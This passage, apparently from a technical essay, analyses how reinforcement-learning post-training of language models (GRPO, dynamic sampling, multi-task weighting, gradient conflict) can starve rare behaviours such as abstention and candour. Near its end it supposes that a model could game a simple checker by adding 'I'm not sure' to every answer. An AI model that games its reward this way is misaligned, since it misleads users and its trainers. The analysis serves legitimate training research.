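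With eight contexts and eight actions, a typical run learned roughly three skills before its first plateau. It then learned the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because the last skills get worse during all the earlier stages, so they start from a very low level. They also suggest that each new skill has to improve without damaging a growing number of old ones, which leaves fewer directions in which the parameters can move. All eight skills interfered with each other in this experiment, whereas real tasks often help each other. Adding actions that are wrong in every context made learning easier, because the learner could learn to avoid them in all contexts at once.

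### A test in Atari games

Schaul and colleagues suggested that interference might explain plateaus in video games, where a player needs different skills in different rooms. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent stopped improving at a score of 6,600. They started a second agent with the same design from where the first got stuck. It had its own network, so its learning could not damage the first agent's play. Together, the two agents scored up to 14,500.

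Across all the Atari games, adding a second agent raised the median score by 25%. Training a single agent for twice as long raised it by only 3.3%, and doubling the size of its network raised it by 7.4%. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first agent's stored experience already included play beyond the point where it stalled, so a failure to explore does not explain the plateau. In Pong, however, practising one part of the game generally reduced the agent's prediction errors in the others, so interference wasn't universal.

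These results are good evidence that interference can stop a large network from improving, but they do not test the full theory of ray interference. The agents learned from a store of past experience instead of only from their latest actions, so the link between performance and training data was weaker than in on-policy learning. The second agent also started every game at the difficult part and got far more practice there.

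### Remedies

Schaul and colleagues discuss ways to weaken either ingredient of ray interference, though they don't propose an algorithm of their own. A developer can reduce interference by giving each task some parameters of its own, removing the conflicting parts of gradients, rescaling the tasks' losses, or reserving capacity for skills that the network learns late. A developer can weaken the link between performance and data by adding examples from exploration or from other agents, replaying rare experiences more often, or rewarding partial success. Methods that protect old skills during continual learning may also help. Curricula that favour whichever task has recently improved most would make the problem worse, because they give more practice to the skill that is already ahead.

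They also mention training a separate network for each task and distilling them all into one, much as DeepSeek now does with its specialist models. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists, each trained on its own domain with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. *MOPD* (2026) presents this kind of distillation as an alternative to mixing all domains in one batch or training on them in sequence.

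Distillation can still damage abilities that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra addressed this by using an earlier checkpoint of the student as an extra teacher. Abstention or refusal would need the same protection if a developer trained specialists only for mathematics, code and other capabilities.

Another remedy changes the policy gradient itself. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies how a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer even within a single context. Suppose three answers earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives them probabilities of 1%, 94% and 5%. The average reward is 0.861, so the mediocre answer, at 0.9, is slightly better than average. Training raises each answer's logit, the number that the policy converts into a probability, in proportion to the answer's probability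 times its advantage. The mediocre answer's logit rises about 26 times as fast as the best answer's. A rewarded behaviour can therefore become less likely at first, even without interference from other prompts.

Their method, Delightful Policy Gradient, gives less weight to updates from rare answers that score below average, because those answers make the mediocre answer look good. They first taught a small network to give the same wrong answer to every image of a handwritten digit, then trained it to recognise the digits. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse ordinary policy gradient did afterwards, while the new method's error rate stayed about the same.

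The method has a weakness when contexts share parameters. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, an action gets a reward of 10 in one context and −100 in another, equally common context, and a single parameter sets its probability in both. Ordinary policy gradient reduces that probability to zero. The new method leaves it at about 12%, because it discounts the large penalty once the action becomes rare. A method that discounts rare, severe failures could be worse for safety training than one that learns slowly.

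### How a delay can become a permanent loss

In the bandit model, interference only delays the weak skill, since every path that starts between the corners ends with both skills mastered. But a real training run can end before that happens. In the worked example, stopping at any time in the first 350 units would leave the weak skill below its starting level. The delay can also be extremely long. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs multi-step problems in which the logit of the best action keeps falling until the learner has made progress elsewhere.

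Sampling can make the loss permanent. The equations use exact gradients, which include a small contribution from the right action however rare it is, but a real batch may not contain that action at all. With 16 answers per prompt and a success rate of 2%, 72% of prompts have no successful answer. At 0.3%, the lowest success rate in the example, 95% have none.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary policy gradient, natural policy gradient and a normalised version of policy gradient on problems with a single context. With exact gradients, all three converged to the best action, and the last two were much faster. With sampled actions, ordinary policy gradient still converged to the best action, though only in the sense that the probability of a remaining shortfall goes to zero. The two faster algorithms had a positive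 chance of settling permanently on a worse action, because they can raise the probability of a sampled action so much that the learner stops trying the others and never corrects the mistake.

PPO and similar algorithms are modelled on natural policy gradient, so this result is relevant to language models. However, PPO and GRPO limit the size of each update, and Mei and colleagues did not analyse them. Two other results suggest ways to prevent the failure. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) identifies on-policy sampling as a root cause and recommends drawing actions from a policy that tries every action often enough. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the expected reward as a baseline can restore convergence for natural policy gradient.

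A KL penalty gives some protection to behaviours that the starting model already shows, but it can also limit how far a rare one rises. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses a standard result: the best policy under the penalty is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. If a behaviour starts at a rate p₀ and earns 1 while everything else earns 0, its final rate is

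p = p₀e^(1/β) / (p₀e^(1/β) + 1 − p₀)

With β = 0.5, a behaviour that starts at 1% can reach only 7%, while one that starts at 30% can reach 76%. With β = 0.1, the behaviour that starts at 1% can reach 99.6%. At the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek used, the limit doesn't matter in practice. The formula also assumes that the network can represent any distribution over answers.

The recovery in the bandit also assumes that the learner can change as easily at time 350 as at the start, but language models may become harder to train. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, found that models with too much supervised fine-tuning became overconfident and improved little during later reinforcement. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that reinforcement on one domain can make later domains harder to learn, and that training on mathematics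 usually makes a model's answers less varied. If mathematics comes first, the model might be harder to change by the time the pressure on abstention eases.

### Where a pretrained language model differs

Schaul and colleagues' bandit design fixes the cosine at −1/2. If the gradients had a cosine of ρ but kept the same lengths, J₂ would fall when J₂(1 − J₂) was less than −ρ · J₁(1 − J₁). With J₁ at 0.5 and ρ at −0.05, J₂ would fall only when it was below about 1.3%, compared with 15% when ρ is −1/2. Weak interference therefore mainly endangers very rare behaviours, and with a positive cosine the weak skill does not fall at all.

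In language models, interference between tasks can help or hurt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines it for pairs of prompts and allows for both effects. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that training on several domains improved results on 16 of 30 competition problems and worsened them on 11. A small average cosine between gradients does not rule out harm, since *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) found nearly perpendicular gradients between domains even where training on one had substantially damaged another.

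A language model also has billions of parameters and can use the details of a prompt to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, so it has many ways to learn to abstain without changing its general tendency to answer. But size may not be enough, since the larger network helped little in the Atari experiments.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning may matter more than size, because they can raise a behaviour's initial frequency. Schaul and colleagues started most of their simulations at low performance, which they admit is artificial with only two actions. If J₂ started at 30% in the worked example instead of 2%, it would rise immediately, at a rate of about 0.036. The model therefore supports the starvation hypothesis only for behaviours that are still rare when reinforcement begins.

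A long plateau can also occur without any negative interference. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simple transformer learning to carry out sequences of operations, with a reward only when the final result was right. Training on short sequences helped with longer ones, and progress was steady if the lengths increased gradually. If the next length was much greater, the model received almost no reward on it for a long time, then learned it quickly.

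In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in a 4B Qwen model trained on a single family of programming puzzles that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO made no progress. When they first trained the model with partial credit for each test passed and then switched to pass-or-fail, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising suddenly to nearly 100%. No second family of tasks could interfere with the first, so the delay came from how rarely the model succeeded.

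To test whether interference causes a plateau, Schaul and colleagues recommend training a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data. For a language model, the equivalent is to train on the unanswerable questions alone, with the same number of those questions and the same starting checkpoint as in the mixed run.

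## How comparing answers in groups can erase the signal for rare behaviours

GRPO gets no gradient from the rewards in a group whose answers all score the same. This happens when the model fails every time or succeeds every time.

Suppose a behaviour appears in each answer independently with probability p. A group of G answers then contains no example of it with probability (1 − p)^G, and consists entirely of examples with probability p^G. All other groups are mixed, and only mixed groups carry a signal:

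| Success rate, p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 30% | 94.2% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small base model that solved only 0.08% of school mathematics problems when the prompt contained no worked examples. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. The low initial rate was largely due to the prompt, and the researchers raised it without any training.

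### A batch with one rare behaviour and one common skill

Suppose a batch has 256 prompts, with eight answers to each. A tenth of the prompts call for a behaviour that the model shows 1% of the time, such as abstention. The rest call for a skill at which it succeeds 30% of the time. The expected numbers of mixed groups are

rare behaviour: 25.6 × (1 − 0.99⁸) ≈ 2

common skill: 230.4 × (1 − 0.7⁸ − 0.3⁸) ≈ 217

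The rare behaviour has 10% of the prompts but less than 1% of the mixed groups, which are the only groups that produce a learning signal. In about 13% of steps it has no mixed group, so nothing in the batch counteracts an update that happens to make it rarer. Comparing answers in groups erases the signal from most of the behaviour's prompts, but over 1,000 steps at the same rate, the model would still get about 2,000 mixed groups for it.

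Larger groups help mainly by raising the rare behaviour's share of the mixed groups. If the developer keeps the total at 2,048 answers but samples 64 for each of 32 prompts, the batch has about 1.5 mixed groups for the rare behaviour and 29 for the common skill. The rare behaviour's share rises from under 1% to about 5%, although its number of mixed groups falls slightly.

A group whose answers all receive the same reward can still affect the model if the objective includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates. On an abstention prompt, the penalty would only pull the model back toward its initial rate of abstaining.

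### What dividing by the standard deviation does

When a rare success appears in a group, GRPO gives it a large advantage. According to a formula in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), if k of G answers succeed, each success gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). A single success among eight answers gets √7, or about 2.6, and the seven failures get about −0.4 each. In an evenly split group, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

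The size of the whole group's update is a better measure of how much the model learns. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this update equals

σ · (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here s₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the successful answers, s₋ is the average over the failures, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For one success among eight, σ is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for an even split. The Dr. GRPO variant omits the division by the standard deviation, which changes the factor from σ to σ² and the two values to 0.11 and 0.25. The division therefore raises a lone success's update from 44% to 66% of an even split's.

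This advantage does not make up for the groups that produce no gradient. If s₊ − s₋ has the same length for both kinds of prompt, which need not hold for real tasks, a prompt for the common skill produces an update about 16 times as large as a prompt for the rare behaviour, averaged over all groups of eight, including those with zero gradient. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the ratio would be 21, both in groups of eight and in very large groups. With the division, the ratio falls to 4.6 in very large groups. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore helps rare behaviours most when groups are large enough to contain them.

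In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why small groups limit the benefit. A mixed group of eight answers has at least one success, so its measured success rate is at least 12.5%, even if the true rate is 1%. With the true rate, GRPO would give a lone success an advantage of about 9.9 instead of 2.6. Yang and colleagues prove that mixed groups underweight successes whenever the true rate is below 1/G, where G is the group size, whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

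Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with eight answers per prompt and starting success rates from a large set of mathematics problems. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts averaged 99% success with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one prompt could not harm another.

In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. Before training, only 4.7% of its answers on the test had the right format. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO raised this to an average of 76.3%, but GRPO without the division lowered it to 0%. The accuracy of the tool calls was similar under both methods, at 30.2% and 29.3%. Without the division, a rewarded but initially rare behaviour disappeared while another skill improved,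 as we would expect if starvation occurred. However, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, and they did not test whether a higher initial rate would have prevented it.

A shortage of mixed groups does not explain all slow learning. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5B Qwen model on 1,023 mathematics problems, including some that earlier researchers had called unlearnable. Those problems produced a mixed group 2.14 times per run on average, compared with 3.13 times for harder problems that the model learned and 5.26 times for easy ones. Average reward per 100 steps rose by 0.042 on the problems called unlearnable, 0.112 on the harder problems that the model learned and 0.380 on the easy ones.

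Yet 22% of the supposedly unlearnable problems had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable one, and still improved slowly. Chakma and colleagues conclude that a lack of usable updates cannot fully explain the slow improvement. They also found that the division gave hard problems about 17% more weight than easy ones when both had mixed groups, so it was not holding the hard problems back. They had not stored the answers from training, so they could not check whether the rare successes were good examples to learn from. For instance, a correct number reached by faulty reasoning would earn the full reward.

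### When the trainer discards zero-gradient prompts

Many developers remove zero-gradient groups from the batch using dynamic sampling, a method from *DAPO* (2025). The trainer discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong, then samples more prompts until the batch is full. DAPO reached the same performance in fewer training steps with this change. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends dynamic sampling above DAPO's other changes for mathematics, though it notes the extra compute used to generate answers that the trainer then discards.

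When a batch contains several kinds of task, dynamic sampling can change their proportions. In the example above, a refilled batch of 256 would have about two abstention prompts and 254 for the common skill, so a developer who chose a mixture with 10% abstention prompts would train on one with less than 1%. The filter doesn't worsen the imbalance between the two gradients, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the reward gradient. But it does remove those prompts from any KL penalty, and because the batch is still full, a developer who doesn't count the surviving prompts by task may miss the imbalance.

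How a trainer refills the batch can make the imbalance worse. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a trainer that drops the zero-gradient prompts, sorts the rest by success rate, and repeats those with the highest rates until the batch reaches a multiple of the minibatch size. With a minibatch size of 64, the trainer would add 37 repeats to the 219 mixed groups in the example to reach 256, almost certainly all from the common skill.

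Permanently removing prompts is a greater danger. If a developer tests each abstention prompt eight times before training and deletes those with no success, 92% of them will be deleted, even though the model would sometimes have abstained on each one. Chakma and colleagues found 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. In a separate test with 128 attempts per problem, the model solved 116 of them at least once. A filter based on a few answers would have wrongly classified many learnable problems as impossible.

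Sampling more answers to prompts where success is rare avoids this mistake, but it takes a lot of computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a trainer needs 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average to get at least one success and one failure, where p is the success rate. That is about 4 answers when p is 30% and 100 when p is 1%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling with a fixed group size pushes training toward problems of medium difficulty, and it gives harder prompts more samples instead.

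Another remedy gives more weight to the successes that do appear. In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that with eight answers and a success rate of 10%, dynamic sampling nearly doubles the average penalty on a wrong answer but leaves the average credit for a right one unchanged. This is partly because dynamic sampling removes wrong answers with zero advantage, which raises the average penalty on the rest. Within each remaining group, the advantages still add up to zero.

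Their remedy does change the balance within a group, by doubling the advantage of correct answers whenever fewer than half of the group's answers are correct. It raised the average accuracy of two Qwen models on seven mathematics tests to about 5 percentage points above that of the best other method. The rule is not specific to mathematics, so a developer could also apply it to rare abstentions.

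A trainer can also try to learn from groups in which every answer failed. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared several such methods on two small Qwen models. Two used no outside help. One based its signal on the model's uncertainty at each token, and the other penalised confident wrong answers more heavily. Both scored close to ordinary GRPO. Penalising a failed answer discourages it but doesn't identify which of the many other possible answers would have earned a reward.

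### Giving weak tasks more of the batch

*Multi-Task GRPO* addresses both the imbalance between tasks and the distortion caused by filtering. In their main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model on three kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target; in Zebra puzzles, it works out from clues who has which property; and in ARC, it infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a fourth case. Under ordinary GRPO, Countdown dominated while the other two lagged.

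In supervised learning, a common way to help weak tasks is to give more weight to tasks with a high loss. This fails with GRPO because its loss does not measure how well the model performs. A zero-gradient group adds nothing to the loss, whether its answers all failed or all succeeded, so a task the model cannot do at all can look the same as one it has mastered.

Ramesh and colleagues use the rewards themselves to set the weights. Let J_k be the average reward on task k, and let I_k be the change in that task's GRPO objective after the latest update. Each task gets a score

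s_k = I_k + λJ_k

and the algorithm raises the weight of tasks whose score is below the weighted average. A large λ directs training toward the task with the lowest reward, and a small λ directs it toward tasks that are improving slowly.

These weights have little effect if the filter removes most of a weak task's prompts. When Ramesh and colleagues used the weights without correcting for this, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 0.45 of the prompts that survived filtering. Their sampler therefore sets a target number of mixed groups for each task and keeps generating answers until it meets the targets or reaches a maximum number of rounds. It also estimates how often each task produces zero-gradient groups and samples more prompts from tasks that lose more prompts to the filter.

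The three-puzzle experiment tested each part separately:

| Method | Adaptive weights | Fixed shares after filtering | Accuracy on the worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | No | 30.3% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights | Yes | No | 41.9% |
| DAPO | No | No | 52.6% |
| GRPO with the sampler | No | Yes | 54.6% |
| Multi-Task GRPO | Yes | Yes | 58.8% |

Adaptive weights alone lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%. The sampler alone, with equal weights for the three tasks, raised it to 68.9%, compared with 65.2% for DAPO.

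DAPO's result shows that dynamic sampling can help the weakest task, even though it does not preserve the mixture. But this experiment used 72 answers per prompt, enough for a behaviour with a 1% success rate to produce groups with both successes and failures about half the time. DAPO also relaxes the clipping of updates that make an answer more likely, so dynamic sampling may not account for all of the improvement.

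The gains also appeared with smaller groups. With eight answers per prompt and nine tasks (an easy, a medium and a hard version of each puzzle), Multi-Task GRPO reached 46.3% accuracy on the worst task, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. A larger λ raised accuracy on the worst task but lowered average accuracy. For a 7B Qwen model trained on mathematics, ARC and science questions, accuracy on the worst task was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with Multi-Task GRPO.

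Ramesh and colleagues also tried the strictest version of their objective, which counts only the worst task. The weights collapsed onto whichever task was doing worst, then jumped when another task fell behind. Countdown had almost no weight for most of the run, and both worst-task and average accuracy were low. A penalty on extreme weights prevented the collapse, but by pushing the weights back toward equality. A developer who put all the weight on abstention whenever it was the weakest behaviour could expect similar swings.

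None of these tasks was a safety behaviour. To apply the method to abstention, the trainer would have to treat it as a separate task. Getting 26 mixed groups from the abstention prompts in the earlier example would take about 330 prompts, or 2,650 answers, which is more than the whole original batch. That is about thirteen times the task's normal share, but Ramesh and colleagues cap the extra sampling for any one task at five times. And if abstention lagged because of a faulty checker or a real trade-off, the algorithm would keep giving it more weight without solving the problem.

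### Several rewards for one answer

Comparing answers in groups can also blur the signal when an answer can earn more than one reward. Consider a group of eight answers to a difficult factual question. Four are correct and three are wrong, and none of these seven expresses doubt. The eighth is wrong but candid, because it says it may be wrong. Accuracy and candour each earn a reward of 1.

Instead of normalising the total, the method in *GDPO* normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

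| Answers | Correct | Candid | Advantage from the total | Advantage from separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Yes | No | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| One | No | Yes | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| Three | No | No | −1.29 | −1.38 |

Normalising each reward separately gives the candid answer a larger advantage than each correct answer, because candour is rarer in this group. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

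Normalising the total reward hides how many rewards an answer earned. Suppose answers can earn one reward for being correct and another for being candid, and a group has two answers, one of which earns nothing. If the other earns one reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, using the sample standard deviation. If it earns both, the advantages are the same. Normalising each reward separately doubles the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and +1.41, so an answer that is both correct and candid is reinforced more strongly. In the tool-calling experiment, normalising separately raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

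Separate normalisation does not always recover the signal. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers and the rewards r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1). The totals are (1, 1, 1), so ordinary GRPO learns nothing. They state that their method would give non-zero advantages. Each reward does have non-zero advantages on its own:

r₁: (+0.71, +0.71, −1.41)

r₂: (−0.71, −0.71, +1.41)

At equal weights, however, these add up to (0, 0, 0), and rescaling across the batch leaves them at zero. The same happens whenever every answer in a group earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards. If two answers are correct but overconfident and the third is wrong but candid, the model learns nothing from the group under either method. With unequal weights, the model moves toward the answers that earn the more heavily weighted reward and away from the others.

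Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, address such conflicts by removing answers on which the rewards disagree. The strict version of their filter drops any answer that has a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another, while a milder version keeps those on which one advantage clearly outweighs the other. They report better results than GDPO on tool calling and on a task that combined helpfulness with safety. For accuracy and candour, though, the strict filter could remove the answers that matter most. In the group of eight, it would drop the four correct answers and the candid one, leaving only the three that were neither.

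### When the easier reward wins

One reward can also be easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained reasoning models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Within about 100 training steps, the models learned to write short answers, and their accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7B DeepSeek model exceeded the limit. Its answers became clearly longer only when the weight was reduced to 0.25.

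A more reliable fix was to pay the length reward only if the answer was also correct. The results below are for the 7B model on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
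| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Combining separate normalisation with a conditional reward gave the highest accuracy, though more answers exceeded the length limit. Adjusting the weight on length also had a more predictable effect after this change.

Accuracy and candour are harder to combine in this way. If a simple checker rewards any expression of doubt, a model that discovers this easy reward may add "I'm not sure" to everything. Rewarding candour only when the answer is correct would stop the model from earning that reward with a wrong answer. But it would also give no reward for admitting ignorance, and would reward doubt only when the model turned out to be right.

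Reversing the condition, so that a correct answer is rewarded only if it is also candid, protects candour but can make both rewards rare. Suppose the model is correct 30% of the time and candid 1% of the time, independently. Only 0.3% of answers would then earn the accuracy reward, and the share of groups of eight with any signal for accuracy would fall from 94% to about 2%. Training on accuracy would almost stop until the model became candid more often.

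## Whether the gradients of different goals conflict or merely differ in size

Even when a batch contains mixed groups for a rare behaviour, the optimiser adds their gradient to the gradients of every other goal. According to premise 3, the other gradients can then outweigh it in two ways. They may point against it and make the behaviour less likely, or they may be so much larger that it contributes only a small part of each step.

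### Conflict and imbalance in two small examples

As in the bandit model, two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. In the earlier two-parameter example, the gradient was (10, 0) for mathematics and (−1, 1) for abstention, and a step along their sum lowered the abstention score. The two gradients have a dot product of −10 and lengths of 10 and √2, so the cosine is about −0.71.

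Gradients are imbalanced when they differ in length. Suppose the mathematics gradient is (10, 0) and the abstention gradient is (0, 1). Their cosine is zero, and a step along their sum, (10, 1), improves both scores, in proportion to 100 and 1. Abstention suffers only if something limits the step. Many trainers clip the summed gradient to a maximum length. With a maximum of 1, the sum shrinks to about (0.995, 0.1), and abstention improves at a tenth of the rate it would if trained alone. Lowering the learning rate to keep the mathematics updates stable also slows improvement in abstention.

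The choice of optimiser also affects this imbalance. The widely used Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. In this example it would move both parameters by about the same amount, and the imbalance would vanish, but only because each goal has its own parameter. If the gradients were (7, 7) and (0.7, −0.7), they would still be perpendicular and differ tenfold in length, but Adam would turn their sum, (7.7, 6.3), into a step along roughly (1, 1), which doesn't improve abstention.

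Length also decides how much damage a conflict does. For gradients g₁ and g₂ with cosine c, a step along their sum changes the second score in proportion to |g₂|² + c|g₁||g₂|, which is negative when

c < −|g₂| / |g₁|

If the two goals' gradients, g₁ and g₂, are equally long, a step along their sum never makes either goal worse. If g₁ is ten times as long as g₂, the step makes the second goal worse whenever the cosine between the gradients is below −0.1.

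### Gradient projection and its critics

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. On the conflicting pair above, it works like this:

1. Take the dot product of the two gradients. It is −10, so they conflict. If it had been zero or positive, PCGrad would have left both unchanged.
2. Remove the part of the mathematics gradient that opposes abstention: (10, 0) − (−10/2) · (−1, 1) = (5, 5).
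3. Remove the part of the original abstention gradient that opposes mathematics: (−1, 1) − (−10/100) · (10, 0) = (0, 1).
4. Add the results to get (5, 6).

A step along (5, 6) raises the abstention score in proportion to 1, whereas a step along the plain sum lowers it in proportion to 8. The mathematics score rises in proportion to 50 instead of 90, so it loses almost half of its gain. PCGrad leaves the imbalanced pair, (10, 0) and (0, 1), unchanged because their dot product is zero.

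With more than two goals, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, CAGrad, reports that this order matters a lot in practice and suggests that removing the conflicting part may therefore not always be right. It also states that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and that PCGrad's convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex losses.

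Projection may do nothing that well-chosen weights would not. The step (5, 6) equals 1.1 times the mathematics gradient plus 6 times the abstention gradient, so a developer using those weights would have taken the same step. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that a sum with well-chosen weights matched the specialised methods across a range of language and vision tasks, but it left reinforcement learning as an open question. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) tested reinforcement learning in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* and found that a plain unweighted sum, combined with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, matched or beat the specialised methods there and in supervised learning. They suggest that the specialised methods may help partly by acting as regularisation.

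The search for good weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* took too much computation to recommend for general use, and fixed weights can't adapt when a behaviour's gradient grows or shrinks during training. Gradient methods need a separate gradient for each task, and *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) identifies memory as their main bottleneck. For language models, Chen and colleagues add that gradients are noisy in such large parameter spaces, and that a correction like CAGrad's can overshoot toward the goal the developer cares about less. They cap each goal's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it.

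### How unequal the gradients are

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured the imbalance directly. They used GRPO to train three models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on two mixtures of tasks. One mixture combined programming problems, Countdown puzzles, competition mathematics from the MATH dataset, and questions about financial tables. The other combined MATH, the harder mathematics dataset DeepScaleR, and simple arithmetic. Each prompt was equally likely to come from any task in the mixture.

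Noise makes a gradient look longer than it is, because random errors add to its squared length. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half, computed a gradient from each half and took the dot product of the two, in which independent errors average out. To save computation, they used only the gradients for the last attention block. In one of the models they also checked the first and middle blocks, where the same tasks dominated.

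In the 7B Qwen model, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the MATH gradient, so the gradient itself was up to 3.9 times as long. In the all-mathematics mixture, the squared length of the arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the other tasks, so it was up to 5.7 times as long. At those ratios, the longer gradient would worsen performance on the other task if the cosine between them were below −0.26 in the first case or −0.17 in the second.

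Large gradients would be reasonable for the tasks with the most left to learn, but Wu and colleagues found them in tasks that were improving little. They measured each task's gain as its average reward in the steps after a given point minus its average in the steps before. Programming had the largest gradients throughout and one of the lowest gains. Arithmetic had the lowest gains in the second half of training, yet its gradients were still the largest. This differs from the bandit model, in which the pressure from a strong skill fades as the skill nears perfection. Every task's gradient shrank over time, but a nearly mastered task could still dominate the others.

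Convex analysis offers a partial explanation. If f is a task's loss and f* the lowest loss it can reach, then under standard assumptions

2μ ≤ |∇f|² / (f − f*) ≤ 2β

where μ and β describe how curved the loss is. Within one task, a longer gradient therefore tends to mean more room for improvement. Different tasks have different values of μ and β, so the comparison breaks down between them. Wu and colleagues also looked at rewards, the size of the advantages, and the lengths of prompts and answers, and none of these accounted for the differences between tasks.

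They then drew more prompts from the tasks with larger gradients, while guaranteeing each task at least a tenth of the samples. Average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, though it should have risen if gradient size tracked potential gains. The largest drop was in the 7B Qwen model on the mathematics mixture, from 69.7% to 66.0%. Accuracy on DeepScaleR fell from 41.4% to 34.2%, while arithmetic improved only from 99.2% to 99.6%.

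So extra practice on the dominant task can limit gains on the others. It is less clear whether the ordinary imbalance in gradient size does the same, because Wu and colleagues did not test a method that equalises the gradients. Most of the tasks with smaller gradients also gained more than programming did, so the imbalance had not starved them.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning keeps tasks apart

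Wu and colleagues measured the length of the gradients but not their direction. *GUPO* (2026) compared the gradients of different prompts within GRPO batches and found a negative cosine in 262 of 563 pairs, or 46.5%. Two random directions have a negative cosine half the time, so this figure is not in itself evidence of much conflict, and the size of the cosine matters more than its sign.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, provide the best evidence that it is usually tiny. They trained a 1.5B DeepSeek model on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. In most of their analysis they used low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They compared training on all four tasks mixed together with training on them in stages, one after another:

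| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised, staged | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| GRPO, mixed | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% |
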